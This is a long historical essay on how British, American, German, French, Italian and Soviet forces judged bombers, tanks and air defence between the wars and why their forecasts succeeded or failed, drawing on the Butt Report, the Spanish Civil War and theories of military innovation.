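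British planners estimated casualties from bombing by multiplying the tonnage of bombs they expected by a fixed number of casualties per ton. Titmuss found in *The Expected Consequences* that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where that number came from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, and the Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. After raids on Barcelona in 1938, civil defence planners raised the number to 72 casualties per ton.

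As early as 1925, the army's General Staff objected to the Air Staff's estimate, pointing out that only half the German aeroplanes sent by day had reached London and that the defences, once reasonably efficient, had destroyed 22 per cent of the attackers. The Air Staff replied that its estimate was, if anything, a little low.

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results. In 1940 and 1941 a ton of bombs caused between 15 and 20 casualties in London and other large cities. German aircraft dropped less on London in the whole war than the Air Staff had expected them to drop in a fortnight, and air attack of all kinds killed about 60,000 British civilians. Shelters and evacuation, which the forecasts helped to prompt, explain part of the gap. Titmuss thinks the gap is too wide for them to explain all of it, and also blames an uncritical use of old evidence and a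 lack of research into the effects of bombs. But the planners underestimated the damage that a ton of bombs would do to homes, and bombing drove 35 people out of their houses for every civilian killed.

The forecasts influenced policy before the war began. In October 1941 Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the head of the RAF that the Air Staff's picture of the destruction bombing would cause had depressed the statesmen of the 1930s and played a part in the abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938. The Air Staff conceded that its pre-war estimates had been largely "crystal gazing", but blamed the abandonment on bankers and economists who feared the cost of rearming.

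### What the RAF tested

The RAF also had to judge its own bombers, and here it could have gathered better evidence. In 1932 the Chief of the Air Staff told a committee that crews on the North-West Frontier of India could hit a particular sheikh's house. Those crews faced no opposition in the air, so their success was poor evidence that bombers could hit a German factory.

A crew first had to find the factory. For most of the 1930s the RAF expected the pilot to navigate as well as fly, and he did much of his flying near his own aerodrome, where he knew the landmarks. Over two years, pilots of Bomber Command, the force that would carry out the offensive, made 478 forced landings because they were lost. Above cloud they had to rely on dead reckoning, working out their position from speed, heading, time and an estimate of the wind. In May 1939 a group commander reported that by day this method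 would bring an aircraft to within about 50 miles of its target, an error large enough to put a crew bound for Cologne over Dortmund.

In 1938 crews flew 148,458 hours by day and 14,615 by night, and little of the night flying took place in real darkness. Air Staff planners had warned in 1924 that night bombers would have to fly alone, would struggle to identify their targets and would drop great weights of bombs on unimportant places.

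Crews in bomb-aiming trials flew in daylight and good weather, often at heights that anti-aircraft guns would have made impossible in war, and did not have to search for the target. Some squadrons scored well, but Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the commander of Bomber Command, told a committee in March 1938 that such results bore no relation to bombing in war. Trials of flares for night attacks were similarly unrealistic because crews dropped them near aerodromes and bombing ranges, over familiar and lighted country. The final report acknowledged that the results might not hold in war.

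Ludlow-Hewitt asked for six modern bombers and a special unit to work on these problems, an idea an Air Ministry committee had first discussed in 1934. The Air Ministry agreed, but the unit needed a range of 25 square miles, and civilian authorities objected to every site. The RAF did not set it up until 1940.

The RAF had just as little evidence on whether bombers could defend themselves. Fighters and bombers practised seriously against each other only in occasional large exercises. In July 1939 Ludlow-Hewitt wrote that his gunners had no real confidence that they could use their equipment efficiently in war. The Air Staff had rejected escort fighters since 1923 because it believed a fighter with enough fuel to reach Germany would lose to the short-range fighters defending the country.

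The RAF learned from realistic bombing trials but rarely ran them. In one, crews bombed an aerodrome on Salisbury Plain with aircraft and vehicles scattered around it, and did almost no damage. The result considerably influenced the Air Staff, which had been thinking of attacking German airfields. Webster and Frankland attribute the shortage of such trials partly to the hurry after 1934, when the government had promised to match German air strength. New squadrons counted towards that promise, unlike navigation schools and bombing ranges.

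### The American manoeuvres

American officers tested fighters against bombers, but for several years most of them wrongly concluded that fighters could not stop a bombing attack. Major Walter Frank, who umpired the Air Corps manoeuvres in Ohio in 1929, doubted that any air force could stop a well-organised attack. In 1933 the Air Corps practised defending the Pacific coast against an imaginary fleet and its aircraft. General Oscar Westover, the Assistant Chief of the Air Corps, concluded that "no known agency can frustrate the accomplishment of a bombardment mission."

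Frank had noticed a narrower problem, that the fighters had trouble finding the bombers. Claire Chennault, a fighter pilot who taught at the Tactical School, later described how a fighter unit would receive a report at 9.15 that bombers had passed a point twenty miles away at 9.00. The fighters flew there, saw nothing and went home, and the umpires took this as proof that fighters could not intercept. The fastest American bomber of the mid-1930s flew at 235 mph, so by 9.15 it would have been nearly 60 miles from the reported position.

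Chennault also described a Pacific coast exercise in which the defending squadrons took off in strict order and circled until their group commander joined them. By then the bombers had attacked and left. Only a few fighters at an outlying field, which took off as soon as the warning came, intercepted any bombers. Chennault was a fierce partisan who wrote these memoirs in the 1940s, but his explanation fits Frank's report. The exercises measured how fighters performed with almost no warning, and Westover treated the result as the limit of what fighters could do.

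In May 1933 the Air Corps tested a network of ground observers around Fort Knox, Kentucky. Soldiers manned 69 observation posts connected by telephone and three with radios, spread across some 16,000 square miles. They had little training and no instruments, so they reported a bomber's height only as "Low", "High" or "Very High". The posts were arranged in bands about 25 miles apart, which allowed bombers to change course unseen between them. The innermost band was about 60 miles from the fort, a distance a bomber flying four miles a minute would cover in 15 minutes. In that time the fighters had to take off, climb and find it.

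Even with this crude network, the fighters made many more interceptions than in earlier exercises. Chennault recalled that they succeeded on every attempt, day and night, and that the bomber crews complained that the conditions were unfair. The official report acknowledged the interceptions but did not discuss what they might mean for the future. The interceptions showed that warning was a separate problem from fighter performance and that the Air Corps could work on it, though they could not show how many bombers the fighters would have shot down. By 1937 the Tactical School was teaching an expanded version of Chennault's warning network, but the Air Corps kept its faith in the unescorted bomber.

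### The crash of the Model 299

The Air Corps also needed a bomber that could do what the school taught. In a 1935 competition, Boeing entered the four-engined Model 299 against twin-engined designs from Douglas and Martin. That August, the Model 299 flew about 2,100 miles nonstop from Seattle to Wright Field in Ohio. It averaged more than 230 mph, slightly above the top speed of the army's standard fighter, the P-26.

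On 30 October the Model 299 took off from Wright Field, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. The crew had not released a lock that held the control surfaces still on the ground to prevent wind damage. The crash killed the army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower.

The accident was evidence about operating practice and did not cast doubt on the aircraft's speed, range or load. But the Boeing had not completed the evaluation, so under the rules it could not win. The army ordered 133 Douglas B-18s, which were also much cheaper, and bought only 13 Boeings for service tests instead of the 65 that Air Corps officers had hoped for. Pilots then wrote checklists for the new bomber, which dealt with the cause of the crash without changing the design.

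The army's leaders could argue for the cheaper aircraft because they had little money and no agreed need for such a long-range bomber. But the decision left the Air Corps with little more than a dozen of the Boeings, which it called B-17s, until 1939. With so few, it could not learn much about how large formations of them would fare against modern fighters.

### Rehearsing with radar that did not exist

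In Britain, scientists worked on the warning problem. In 1935 Robert Watson-Watt demonstrated that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its position, the technique now called radar. The chemist Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air defence, saw that knowing a bomber's position would not be enough to intercept it. Somebody on the ground had to work out where a fighter could meet the bomber and tell the fighter pilot in time.

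In July 1936 Tizard asked the Air Ministry for experiments to find out how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if they learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* traces the trials, which began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, who organised the trials for the Air Ministry, and argues that historians have given Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, too much credit for the system that followed.

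The radar chain was not ready, so controllers received the bombers' positions as if radar had supplied them, and navigators in the operations room worked out a course for the fighters. Tizard offered a simple rule for aircraft flying at the same speed. The fighter should steer at the same angle to the line between the two aircraft as the bomber, on the same side, so that their courses form equal sides of a triangle. If they are 40 miles apart, both flying at 200 mph, and the angle is 30 degrees, they meet after each has flown about 23 miles, which takes seven minutes. If the bomber turns, the controller measures the new angle and gives the fighter a new course.

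At first the bombers flew straight from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn at will, the controllers had to keep redirecting the fighters, which sometimes missed altogether. The controllers improved with practice, and by April 1937, still without radar, they had brought fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 experiments, even when it changed height, speed and course.

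The real equipment was much less impressive at the time. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the RAF planned an air exercise for September 1936 with five radar stations, but only one was ready and the demonstration was nearly disastrous. An observer who judged radar by that exercise would have seen little value in it. At Biggin Hill, the RAF could develop the method of using radar separately from the immature equipment, while engineers built the stations.

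The early experiments also left out jamming, large numbers of raids at once and the problem of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, though officers took up these questions from 1937. The bombers were Westland Wallace biplanes, which proved too slow for later trials. Night interception made little progress, and the RAF had no effective answer to night bombers until it brought airborne radar into use in 1941. The results of the experiments nevertheless convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day, according to Purbeck Radar.

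In November 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". His forecast depended on fighters and warning as much as on bombers, and it was out of date within six years. The Air Staff admitted in a circular of November 1938 that it had tended to overstate this claim, because the defence had grown stronger. Nobody could have predicted radar in 1928, but Trenchard was wrong to treat the weakness of the defence as permanent after Milne had warned him that it might not be.

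According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for. Fighters were cheaper than bombers and easier to build. In the summer of 1940, controllers used radar and ground observers to direct them against German daylight raids, and the RAF won the Battle of Britain.

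Bomber Command got much less from the scientists. Tizard also chaired a committee on air offence, but it had no direct link with the bomber squadrons and no operational unit for its experiments. In November 1938 he wrote that nobody seemed very anxious to have its advice. As a result, the RAF's plans still relied on its own bombers holding off German fighters in daylight, even though it knew that controlled fighters could find bombers over Kent.

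### The Butt Report and the raids of 1943

Bomber Command abandoned those plans in the first winter of the war. On 18 December 1939, German fighters shot down 12 of 22 Wellington bombers flying near Wilhelmshaven in clear weather. Bomber Command then switched to night attacks, for which it had trained least.

In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had asked for the inquiry. Butt found that one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon.

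About a third of the aircraft sent out had not claimed to attack, so only 22 per cent of the whole force came within five miles of the target. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, and many of the bombs that Butt counted as successes must have landed in fields.

Senior officers at Bomber Command objected that the weather had been bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties and that squadrons tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. These were fair criticisms of the exact figures, but they could not justify the earlier claims. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, accepted that navigation was perhaps the greatest problem in night bombing.

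The Air Staff responded by choosing bigger targets. In September 1941 it proposed destroying 43 German towns with a total of 15 million inhabitants. It based the scale on the German raid on Coventry, when about one ton of bombs fell for every 800 people. At that rate, the plan required 18,750 tons a month. The planners assumed that a quarter of the bombers would reach their target, which raised the load to 75,000 tons. At three tons per aircraft, that meant 25,000 flights a month. A squadron of 16 bombers could make about 100, so the plan needed 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers. Portal suggested to Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

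Churchill wanted a large bomber force, but he objected to "expressing that confidence in terms of arithmetic". The plan had the same weakness as the casualty forecasts, because its main constant came from a single German raid. The planners also assumed, with little evidence, that German workers would be less resilient than British ones.

The Americans joined the offensive in 1942 and bombed by day because they planned to hit individual factories. Their crews had practised mainly in clear weather and with nobody firing at them, using the Norden bombsight, which calculated when to release the bombs. Over Germany they had to bomb through cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry at the end of the war, found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

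On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 376 B-17s to Schweinfurt and Regensburg, beyond the range of their escorts, and lost 60. On 14 October they sent 291 to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, about one in five. At that rate, a force would have less than a third of its aircraft left after six raids. The Americans stopped unescorted raids deep into Germany until long-range fighters were available. Murray writes that in the Army's air forces "doctrine had become dogma", and that crews had to learn the same lessons several times, with the loss of many lives.

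### Were the forecasts right by 1945?

Defenders of the pre-war theorists can argue that the theorists were right about bombers, but too early. Webster and Frankland, who severely criticize the RAF's preparations, judge that British and American bombers eventually played a decisive part in Germany's defeat. In 1944, attacks on synthetic fuel plants cut German aviation fuel production to a small fraction of its former level, a result close to what the Tactical School had promised.

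Bombing killed far fewer people in Germany than the Air Staff's old formula of 17 deaths per ton predicted. The Allies dropped more than a million tons and killed several hundred thousand civilians, well under one per ton. The forecast came true in one extreme case, on the night of 27–28 July 1943, when the RAF dropped about 2,300 tons on Hamburg and the fires killed some 35,000 to 40,000 people, or 15 to 17 per ton. German morale suffered, but the government did not fall and people went on working.

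The bombers of 1944 also succeeded with methods the theorists had dismissed. Long-range escort fighters, mainly the P-51 Mustang, accompanied them to their targets and shot down many German fighters. The Allies had to fight for control of the air, as Milne had predicted in 1928. Night crews used radio and radar aids to find cities, and specially chosen crews marked the targets for the rest. Churchill had anticipated some of this in October 1941, when he replied to Portal that accurate daylight bombing would become possible if the German air force were greatly reduced.

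The theorists were therefore largely right about how destructive bombers could become, but wrong about when and under what conditions. The timing mattered to people who used the forecasts, such as the British ministers who believed in 1938 that Germany could already inflict that kind of destruction on London. The Allies needed several more years, thousands of heavy bombers and the defeat of the German fighter force to inflict it on Germany.

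## Why did institutions read the same evidence differently?

Until the mid-1930s, armed forces judged new weapons mostly by their own trials, so some of their disagreements arose because they had seen different things. The Spanish Civil War (July 1936 to spring 1939) allows a fairer comparison because they could all study the same battles. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union sent tanks, aircraft and men, while Britain, France and the United States watched. The six countries drew different conclusions.

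### Spain as common evidence

The Soviet Union supplied the Spanish Republic with T-26 light tanks, which carried a 45 mm gun. The German tank companies supporting General Francisco Franco's Nationalist rebels had the Panzer I, which carried only machine guns and lost heavily to the T-26. But the T-26 could not withstand the German 37 mm anti-tank gun. Republican tank attacks failed at Seseña in October 1936 and at Fuentes de Ebro in 1937. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026) notes that Republican commanders sent tanks forward a few at a time, without artillery preparation or proper radio contact. An Italian motorised advance also failed at Guadalajara in March 1937, when vehicles stuck in the mud and Republican aircraft attacked the supply lines and reserves behind them.

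In the Spanish Civil War, the Soviet I-16 fighter outclassed its German and Italian opponents until Messerschmitts arrived. German and Italian bombing destroyed most of Guernica, a small Basque town, in April 1937. Over Madrid, however, bombing was much less effective when Republican fighters had adequate warning, and civilians under attack proved more resilient than most forecasters had expected.

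Germany rotated men through its intervention in Spain so that many would learn from it. Between 17,000 and 19,000 Germans served in the Condor Legion, but never more than 6,000 at once. Pilots often stayed for nine to twelve months and then took their experience to other units. The army concluded that tanks had to fight alongside infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns, and it sped up work on the heavier Panzer III and IV.

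That conclusion about combined arms is weak evidence that the Germans learned better than others, because their panzer divisions had included all those arms since October 1935. Changes in German practice are stronger evidence. Fighter pilots replaced their tight three-aircraft formation with two loose pairs. Returning airmen also stressed night flying and navigation in bad weather, which RAF Bomber Command was neglecting in the same years.

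Italy sent over 80,000 soldiers to Spain and learned much less. It kept whole divisions there for long periods, so experience spread slowly. Its army, air force and Fascist militia were rivals and were reluctant to admit failure. Officers filed combat reports, but no staff studied them systematically. Italian forces had the same problems with supply and cooperation in 1940 and 1941.

The Soviet Union gathered good evidence from the Spanish Civil War, but Stalin's purges made it dangerous to use. Soviet observers reported at first that tanks scattered among the infantry lost heavily and failed to break through. This supported Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who wanted large mechanised formations that could strike far behind the front. Stalin's government executed Tukhachevsky in June 1937 and purged the officers around him, and men returning from Spain came under suspicion. In 1939 the Red Army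 broke up its large mechanised formations and divided the tanks among infantry divisions. Rehman argues that officers understood the evidence from Spain but could no longer safely advocate Tukhachevsky's ideas. The army began to rebuild mechanised corps in 1940, after the German victory in France.

During the Spanish Civil War, French attachés saw the value of placing anti-tank guns among the infantry and reported that tank units struggled without good radios. The high command was planning a methodical battle under tight central control, and its planners interpreted the reports to fit that plan. They attributed tank breakthroughs to the peculiar conditions of a civil war and collapsed defences to poor weapons or execution, so no event in Spain could have counted against French doctrine.

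### What the British and Americans reported

Rehman thinks the democracies had the information they needed and misread it. Searle, in *Ideology and Total War*, shows that in Britain the information was often poor as well. In August 1936 the War Office depended mainly on newspapers for news of the Spanish Civil War, and one of its staff described the war as "Rebel v. Rabble". The Foreign Office opposed sending a military representative to Franco's forces, so the War Office relied on short visits and private travellers. One of these travellers was Fuller, the tank theorist, who had joined the British Union of Fascists in 1934 and was writing pro-Franco articles. The Chief of the Imperial General Staff asked him to help collect intelligence, and the War Office thought his first report less partisan than most.

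Several British reports attributed military failure to the Spanish temperament. An assistant attaché wrote in December 1938 that the climate made Spaniards swing between despair and over-confidence. Such explanations, like the American remarks about Japanese flyers, gave officers no reason to look at how the tanks were used.

British intelligence on the air war in Spain improved. In July 1938 Sir Hugh Elles, the former Tank Corps commander, by then responsible for anti-aircraft experiments, complained of "a gap in our intelligence". By the end of the war a British committee was producing detailed studies of air attack and air defence. The RAF used data on the fighters to strengthen its confidence in the Hurricane and Spitfire. But the raids on Spanish towns reinforced the fear of bombers, and planners raised their casualty estimate after the bombing of Barcelona.

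On land, the War Office concluded that tanks were vulnerable without infantry and that the anti-tank gun was gaining the upper hand. It sped up purchases of the two-pounder anti-tank gun. That was sensible, but Rehman argues that if tanks failed without support, the army also needed radios, training and units that would let tanks, infantry and artillery work together, and that it did little to create them.

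Even two men on the same side could disagree about the same battle. At Brunete in July 1937 the Republic attacked with about 120 T-26 tanks, 59,000 men and 150 aircraft. Tom Wintringham, a British Communist who had been an officer in the International Brigades, concluded from the heavy tank losses that tanks would not replace infantry. Ferdinand Otto Miksche, a Czech officer who watched the battle from a Republican corps staff, came to believe that the next war would involve masses of tanks supported by aircraft. Wintringham published his view in 1939, while Miksche published his in *Blitzkrieg* (1941), after the fall of France. Miksche may have understood the battle better, but he also had a year of German victories to help him decide which parts of it mattered.

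Fuller refused to draw any tank lessons for a European war from Spain because of the terrain, the types of tank and the quality of the crews. American advocates of armour made a similar argument, stressing the hills, vineyards and small villages. Fuller and the Americans supported tanks, and they discounted the evidence partly because tanks had done badly, which suggests that enthusiasts could be as selective as sceptics.

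In January 1938 the United States had 32 attachés and assistant attachés covering 46 countries, according to *U.S. Army Attaches and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939* (Juntunen, 1990). They were briefed before they left but had no formal intelligence training. Colonel Stephen Fuqua, the attaché in Spain, was unusually senior for the post, having headed the infantry branch from 1929 to 1933. In the spring of 1937 he reported the general view that the war was a laboratory for testing German and Russian equipment and a "dress rehearsal" for the next war.

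Fuqua made at least 25 trips to observe the fighting, but Juntunen rates his reports as mediocre. They listed troop movements, casualties and unit names but rarely explained how weapons were used or how well they worked. Captain Townsend Griffiss, the assistant attaché for air, questioned Soviet pilots, Spanish mechanics and other attachés, and tried to draw conclusions from what they told him. The publisher of Cortada's *Modern Warfare in Spain*, an edition of Fuqua's reports, credits the reports with important observations on Spanish weapons and troop movements, but it has an interest in promoting the book. Fuqua also worked under restrictions. In October 1936 the War Department refused his request to join a Spanish army as an observer because it feared "embarrassing incidents".

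The attachés' reports were useful overall. Juntunen, quoted in a Small Wars Journal article, summarises them as finding that armies had to use tanks in large numbers together with infantry, aircraft and artillery, and that thicker armour and bigger guns were worth the loss of speed. At the time, the designers of American light tanks were putting speed first, and the army's 1939 field manual made few concessions to the new machines. Arnold, in *Prepared for the Next War?*, also finds that the reports had little effect, and blames political neglect and prejudice against lessons from European conflicts. Aviation was harder to judge. According to *American Aerial Perspectives*, a history thesis, American observers could see the trends in aircraft design but not whether those trends would bring success in future wars.

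### What American intelligence noticed abroad

Attachés also watched foreign forces in peacetime, and Koch writes in *The Role of US Army Attachés Between the World Wars* that they supplied most of what the US Army knew about the Axis forces before December 1941, using open sources rather than espionage. In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), the political scientist Thomas Mahnken compared American intelligence on Japan, Germany and Britain with what those countries were developing. He found that intelligence officers followed established weapons more closely than they searched for new ones, and paid more attention to a method once somebody had used it in war. They also recognised an innovation more easily if their own service was exploring the same field than if it had ignored or rejected the idea.

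American interest in British tanks fits this pattern, since the US Army was assembling its own mechanised force soon after the British one. The Japanese oxygen-fuelled torpedo, which ran several times as far at high speed as American torpedoes, shows how the same habit could mislead. A US naval attaché in Tokyo reported on it before the war, but the Navy's ordnance experts thought such a weapon impracticable, and American crews learned of its range in battle. Pyke finds a narrower gap in reports on Japanese aviation in the 1920s, which were accurate about aircraft, men and factories but focused more on whether Japan could sustain a long air war than on its tactics.

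Mahnken's findings help explain why mistakes lasted, since a service that had rejected an idea at home was also less likely to notice when a rival made it work. They do not explain why the United States failed to act after the Spanish Civil War, when its attachés noticed what was happening and reported it. To explain why armies ignored good reports or acted on bad ones, we need to look at how the institutions worked.

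### Threats, careers, culture and experiment

Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that the international balance of power shapes military doctrine. In his account, armed forces left to themselves tend to prefer offensive doctrines, resist change and pay little attention to their government's foreign policy. When the threat of war grows, civilian leaders intervene and force a change, often with help from dissident officers.

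British air defence is his best case. As Germany rearmed, ministers and civilian scientists pushed for a better defence, and Sir Thomas Inskip bought more fighters than the RAF had asked for. But the same ministers, facing the same threat, also pushed Bomber Command to expand faster than its training could keep up. The American law of 1920 that gave tanks to the infantry was a civilian intervention too, and the German army had begun its serious work on motorised warfare under Seeckt, long before Hitler offered it money and political support. Civilian intervention therefore explains how fast a force changed and what it bought better than it explains whether its ideas were sound.

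Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives more credit to senior officers. He argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected leaders create a promotion path for younger officers who specialise in the new way of fighting. This takes about a generation, because the specialists must first rise high enough to command. Rosen's strongest example is American naval aviation. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, kept aviators inside the Navy's normal career structure, and a 1926 law reserved the command of carriers for qualified aviators and air observers. An ambitious officer like Halsey therefore had a reason to learn to fly, and aviators could expect to command ships.

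Tank officers had worse prospects in the US Army, which gave them no branch of their own until 1940. Britain is harder for Rosen to explain. The Royal Tank Corps offered a separate career, and some of its officers rose, but they used their influence to promote formations with too few infantry and guns. The RAF, an entire service of airmen, overrated the bomber for twenty years. Promotion paths seem to determine whether an idea survives long enough to be tried, but they don't make the idea right, and they give a group of officers a personal interest in it.

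Rosen explains wartime innovation differently. He argues that a force at war needs a new measure of effectiveness before it can see that its methods are failing. Bomber Command fits this closely, since its offensive looked successful until Butt checked the crews' reports against photographs. The better measure revealed the failure but didn't stop the RAF from choosing a poor remedy.

Elizabeth Kier, in *Imagining War* (1997), explains military doctrine by domestic politics and the beliefs that officers share. Left-wing French politicians distrusted a professional army and favoured short conscription, which France cut to one year in 1928. French officers believed that such soldiers could manage only a tightly controlled, mainly defensive battle. Kier argues that politicians set the length of service, but the officers' own culture led them to think that it ruled out attack. France returned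 to two years' service in 1935 and kept the doctrine, which supports her. The French cavalry is partly a counterexample. It served the same republic and drew on the same conscripts, but it built a mobile armoured division because it had to reach Belgium quickly.

Kier describes a British army culture of gentleman officers who valued drill and ceremony above professional skill. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, replies that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanisation and that officers disagreed mainly about its pace. Evans's evidence that cavalry regiments converted eagerly supports Kuo. Domestic politics most clearly overrode military evidence in the Soviet Union, where officers had seen the problem in Spain but the purges stopped them from acting on it.

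Murray and Millett stress the value of a specific opponent and honest experiment. A force that knows whom it will fight, and where, can define the problem it needs to solve. It must then be willing to accept trial results that contradict its preferred answer. The US Navy planned for war with Japan across the Pacific, and its war games led it to abandon the idea of relieving the Philippines immediately. The German army planned for war with France and Poland. British officers testing tanks did not know whether they were preparing for Europe, Egypt or the Afghan frontier, while officers at Biggin Hill in 1936 knew roughly where German bombers would come from.

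Planning for a specific opponent was not enough by itself. Bomber Command was planning to attack Germany from the mid-1930s, yet its crews kept practising in daylight over familiar country. It is also hard to tell whether an experiment was honest without knowing the result. The American umpires of 1941 did not cheat, and their rules reflected what their superiors sincerely believed about guns. It is more useful to ask whether a trial could have embarrassed the people who ordered it. The interception trials could, because a fighter either came within sight of the bomber or did not. The anti-tank rules of 1941 left little chance of an embarrassing result.

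### When innovation makes an army worse

Kuo asks why some changes leave an army weaker, while the other explanations all try to account for successful change. He defines an innovation as a new capability, meaning a force's organisation and equipment together with the doctrine for using them. Building one usually takes men and money from older capabilities, so the army gains only if the new capability adds more fighting power than the old ones lose.

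Kuo expects harmful innovation when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, a condition he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers under that pressure look for ways to do more with less. They accept radical proposals, interpret test results favorably and rush to build the new force before anyone has answered the critics.

The British army is his main case. Britain controlled about a quarter of the world's land after 1918, up from a fifth before the war, while its army shrank from 3.5 million to 350,000 in two years. The government cut the army's budget by a quarter between 1922 and 1925. Fuller offered a way to cope when he argued that one mechanised division would be worth four or more ordinary ones. In 1927, although the Experimental Mechanised Force had lost its main exercise, Milne told it that the army was working "on absolutely the right lines". Liddell Hart dismissed the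 danger that anti-tank guns posed in exercises, partly because umpires represented the guns with flags, which were far cheaper than real guns with tractors and ammunition trailers. The last pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four became standard during the war.

Kuo tests the result in the North African desert between February 1941, when German forces began to arrive, and November 1942. He chose this campaign because the British should have done well there. They had more tanks, artillery and infantry at the start of almost every battle, and open desert suited fast tanks. Yet in 1941 they failed to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk in Operations Brevity and Battleaxe, then lost many tanks relieving it in Operation Crusader. They lost the port after the Battle of Gazala in June 1942.

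German commanders repeatedly drew British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns. Artillery could have suppressed the guns, but the British armoured divisions usually left their field guns and infantry in the rear. Critics of the tank enthusiasts had predicted this problem in the 1920s, and War Office observers had reported it from Spain, but the reports evidently had little influence on how the army designed its armoured division.

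British results improved from July 1942, when the Eighth Army went back to older methods. At Alam Halfa, tanks and anti-tank guns waited behind a ridge until the Germans were within 300 yards before firing, and more than 100 field guns joined in. For the Second Battle of El Alamein that October, General Bernard Montgomery rehearsed an infantry and artillery assault of the kind the army had used in 1918. The battle lasted twelve days and caused 13,110 casualties, close to the 13,000 he had told the medical services to expect.

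Kuo considers four rival explanations. A shortage of money could account for the British failure, but the German army had even less experience with tanks until the mid-1930s. The technology might have misled the British, but the Germans also had tanks and used them differently. British strategic tradition favoured the navy, which makes the army's radicalism harder to explain. An anti-intellectual officer culture does not fit an army whose leaders accepted mechanisation.

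Kuo is less convincing on what else changed in 1942. The infantry received more and better anti-tank guns, and the armoured units received American Grant and Sherman tanks, whose 75 mm guns could fire high explosive at German gun crews. The earlier two-pounder tank gun had no such shell in use, so its crews were poorly equipped to fight anti-tank guns alone. Kuo answers the argument about leadership by pointing out that Erwin Rommel commanded the Germans for most of the period. But the British changed their commanders in June and again in August 1942, just as their results improved. Doctrine probably mattered a good deal, since both British and German commanders commented at the time on the poor cooperation between British tanks and guns. We can't tell from the campaign how much of the improvement came from abandoning the doctrine and how much from the new equipment and commanders.

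Kuo's account of the causes is also questionable. The Cabinet's ten-year assumption reduced the army's commitments on paper even as the empire grew. The US Navy also had a vast ocean to cover on a restricted budget, and it developed carriers successfully while keeping its battleships. This suggests that the shortage itself is less dangerous than letting older skills decay before the new force has proved it can replace them. Kuo says his German case shows only what can happen without a mismatch between commitments and resources, and does not directly test the theory. He was still completing a book on the subject in October 2025, according to the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025).

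### The cases compared

The table sets the main judgements beside the methods behind them. Each entry simplifies an argument that went on for years.

| Force and weapon | Verdict before the test of war | Main way of judging | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British army, tanks | Most powerful in brigades of their own | Umpired exercises with real tanks | Heavy losses to anti-tank guns in the desert, 1941–42 |
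| French infantry, tanks | Best used to support infantry | Experience of 1918 and a 1932 trial | Many tanks scattered among the infantry in 1940 |
| German army, tanks | Powerful when combined with other arms | Studies, dummies, war games and foreign exercises | Breakthrough in 1940, no quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941 |
| Red Army, tanks | By 1939, best spread among infantry | Combat in Spain, filtered by the purges | Policy reversed in 1940 |
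| US Army, anti-tank guns | Able to defeat massed tanks | Umpired manoeuvres of 1941 | Few massed attacks to meet, separate force abolished after the war |
| US Navy, carrier aircraft | Powerful, but carriers easily put out of action | War games, deck trials and fleet exercises | Central to victory in the Pacific, with damage repaired faster than expected |
| RAF, fighters guided by radar | Able to intercept mass raids by day | Interception trials with simulated radar | Victory in 1940, little success at night until 1941 |
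| RAF, bombers | Able to find targets and defend themselves | Theory and trials in easy conditions | About one in five night sorties within five miles of the target in mid-1941 |
| US Air Corps, bombers | Able to fly without escort | Theory and exercises with late warning | About one in five bombers lost over Schweinfurt in October 1943 |

The German army, the US Navy and RAF Fighter Command came closest to the truth. All three rehearsed a method many times and could measure part of the result without an umpire's estimate, such as how long a carrier took to land its aircraft or how near a fighter came to a bomber. Realistic equipment mattered less, since the British army had far more real tanks to experiment with than the Germans did, and the RAF's interception trials began without radar.

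This pattern is suggestive, but nine cases cannot prove it. Posen, Rosen, Kier, Murray and Millett, and Kuo together propose at least five factors. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases also influenced one another. German officers studied British exercises, and the Red Army and the US Army both reorganised their tanks after watching Germany defeat France. Treating these reorganisations as separate evidence for German methods would count the same campaign more than once.

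Hindsight affects the column on methods as well as the one on outcomes, because a victory makes the exercises before it look rigorous. French doctrine would have a better reputation if the Germans had failed on the Meuse, which Frieser thinks was possible. Major-General Arthur Temperley, a British military correspondent, wrote in October 1937 that the war in Spain had confirmed the growing strength of the defence. He had good reason to think so on the evidence of 1937, and anti-tank guns later destroyed a great many British tanks in the desert, but he now looks mistaken because of what happened in May 1940.

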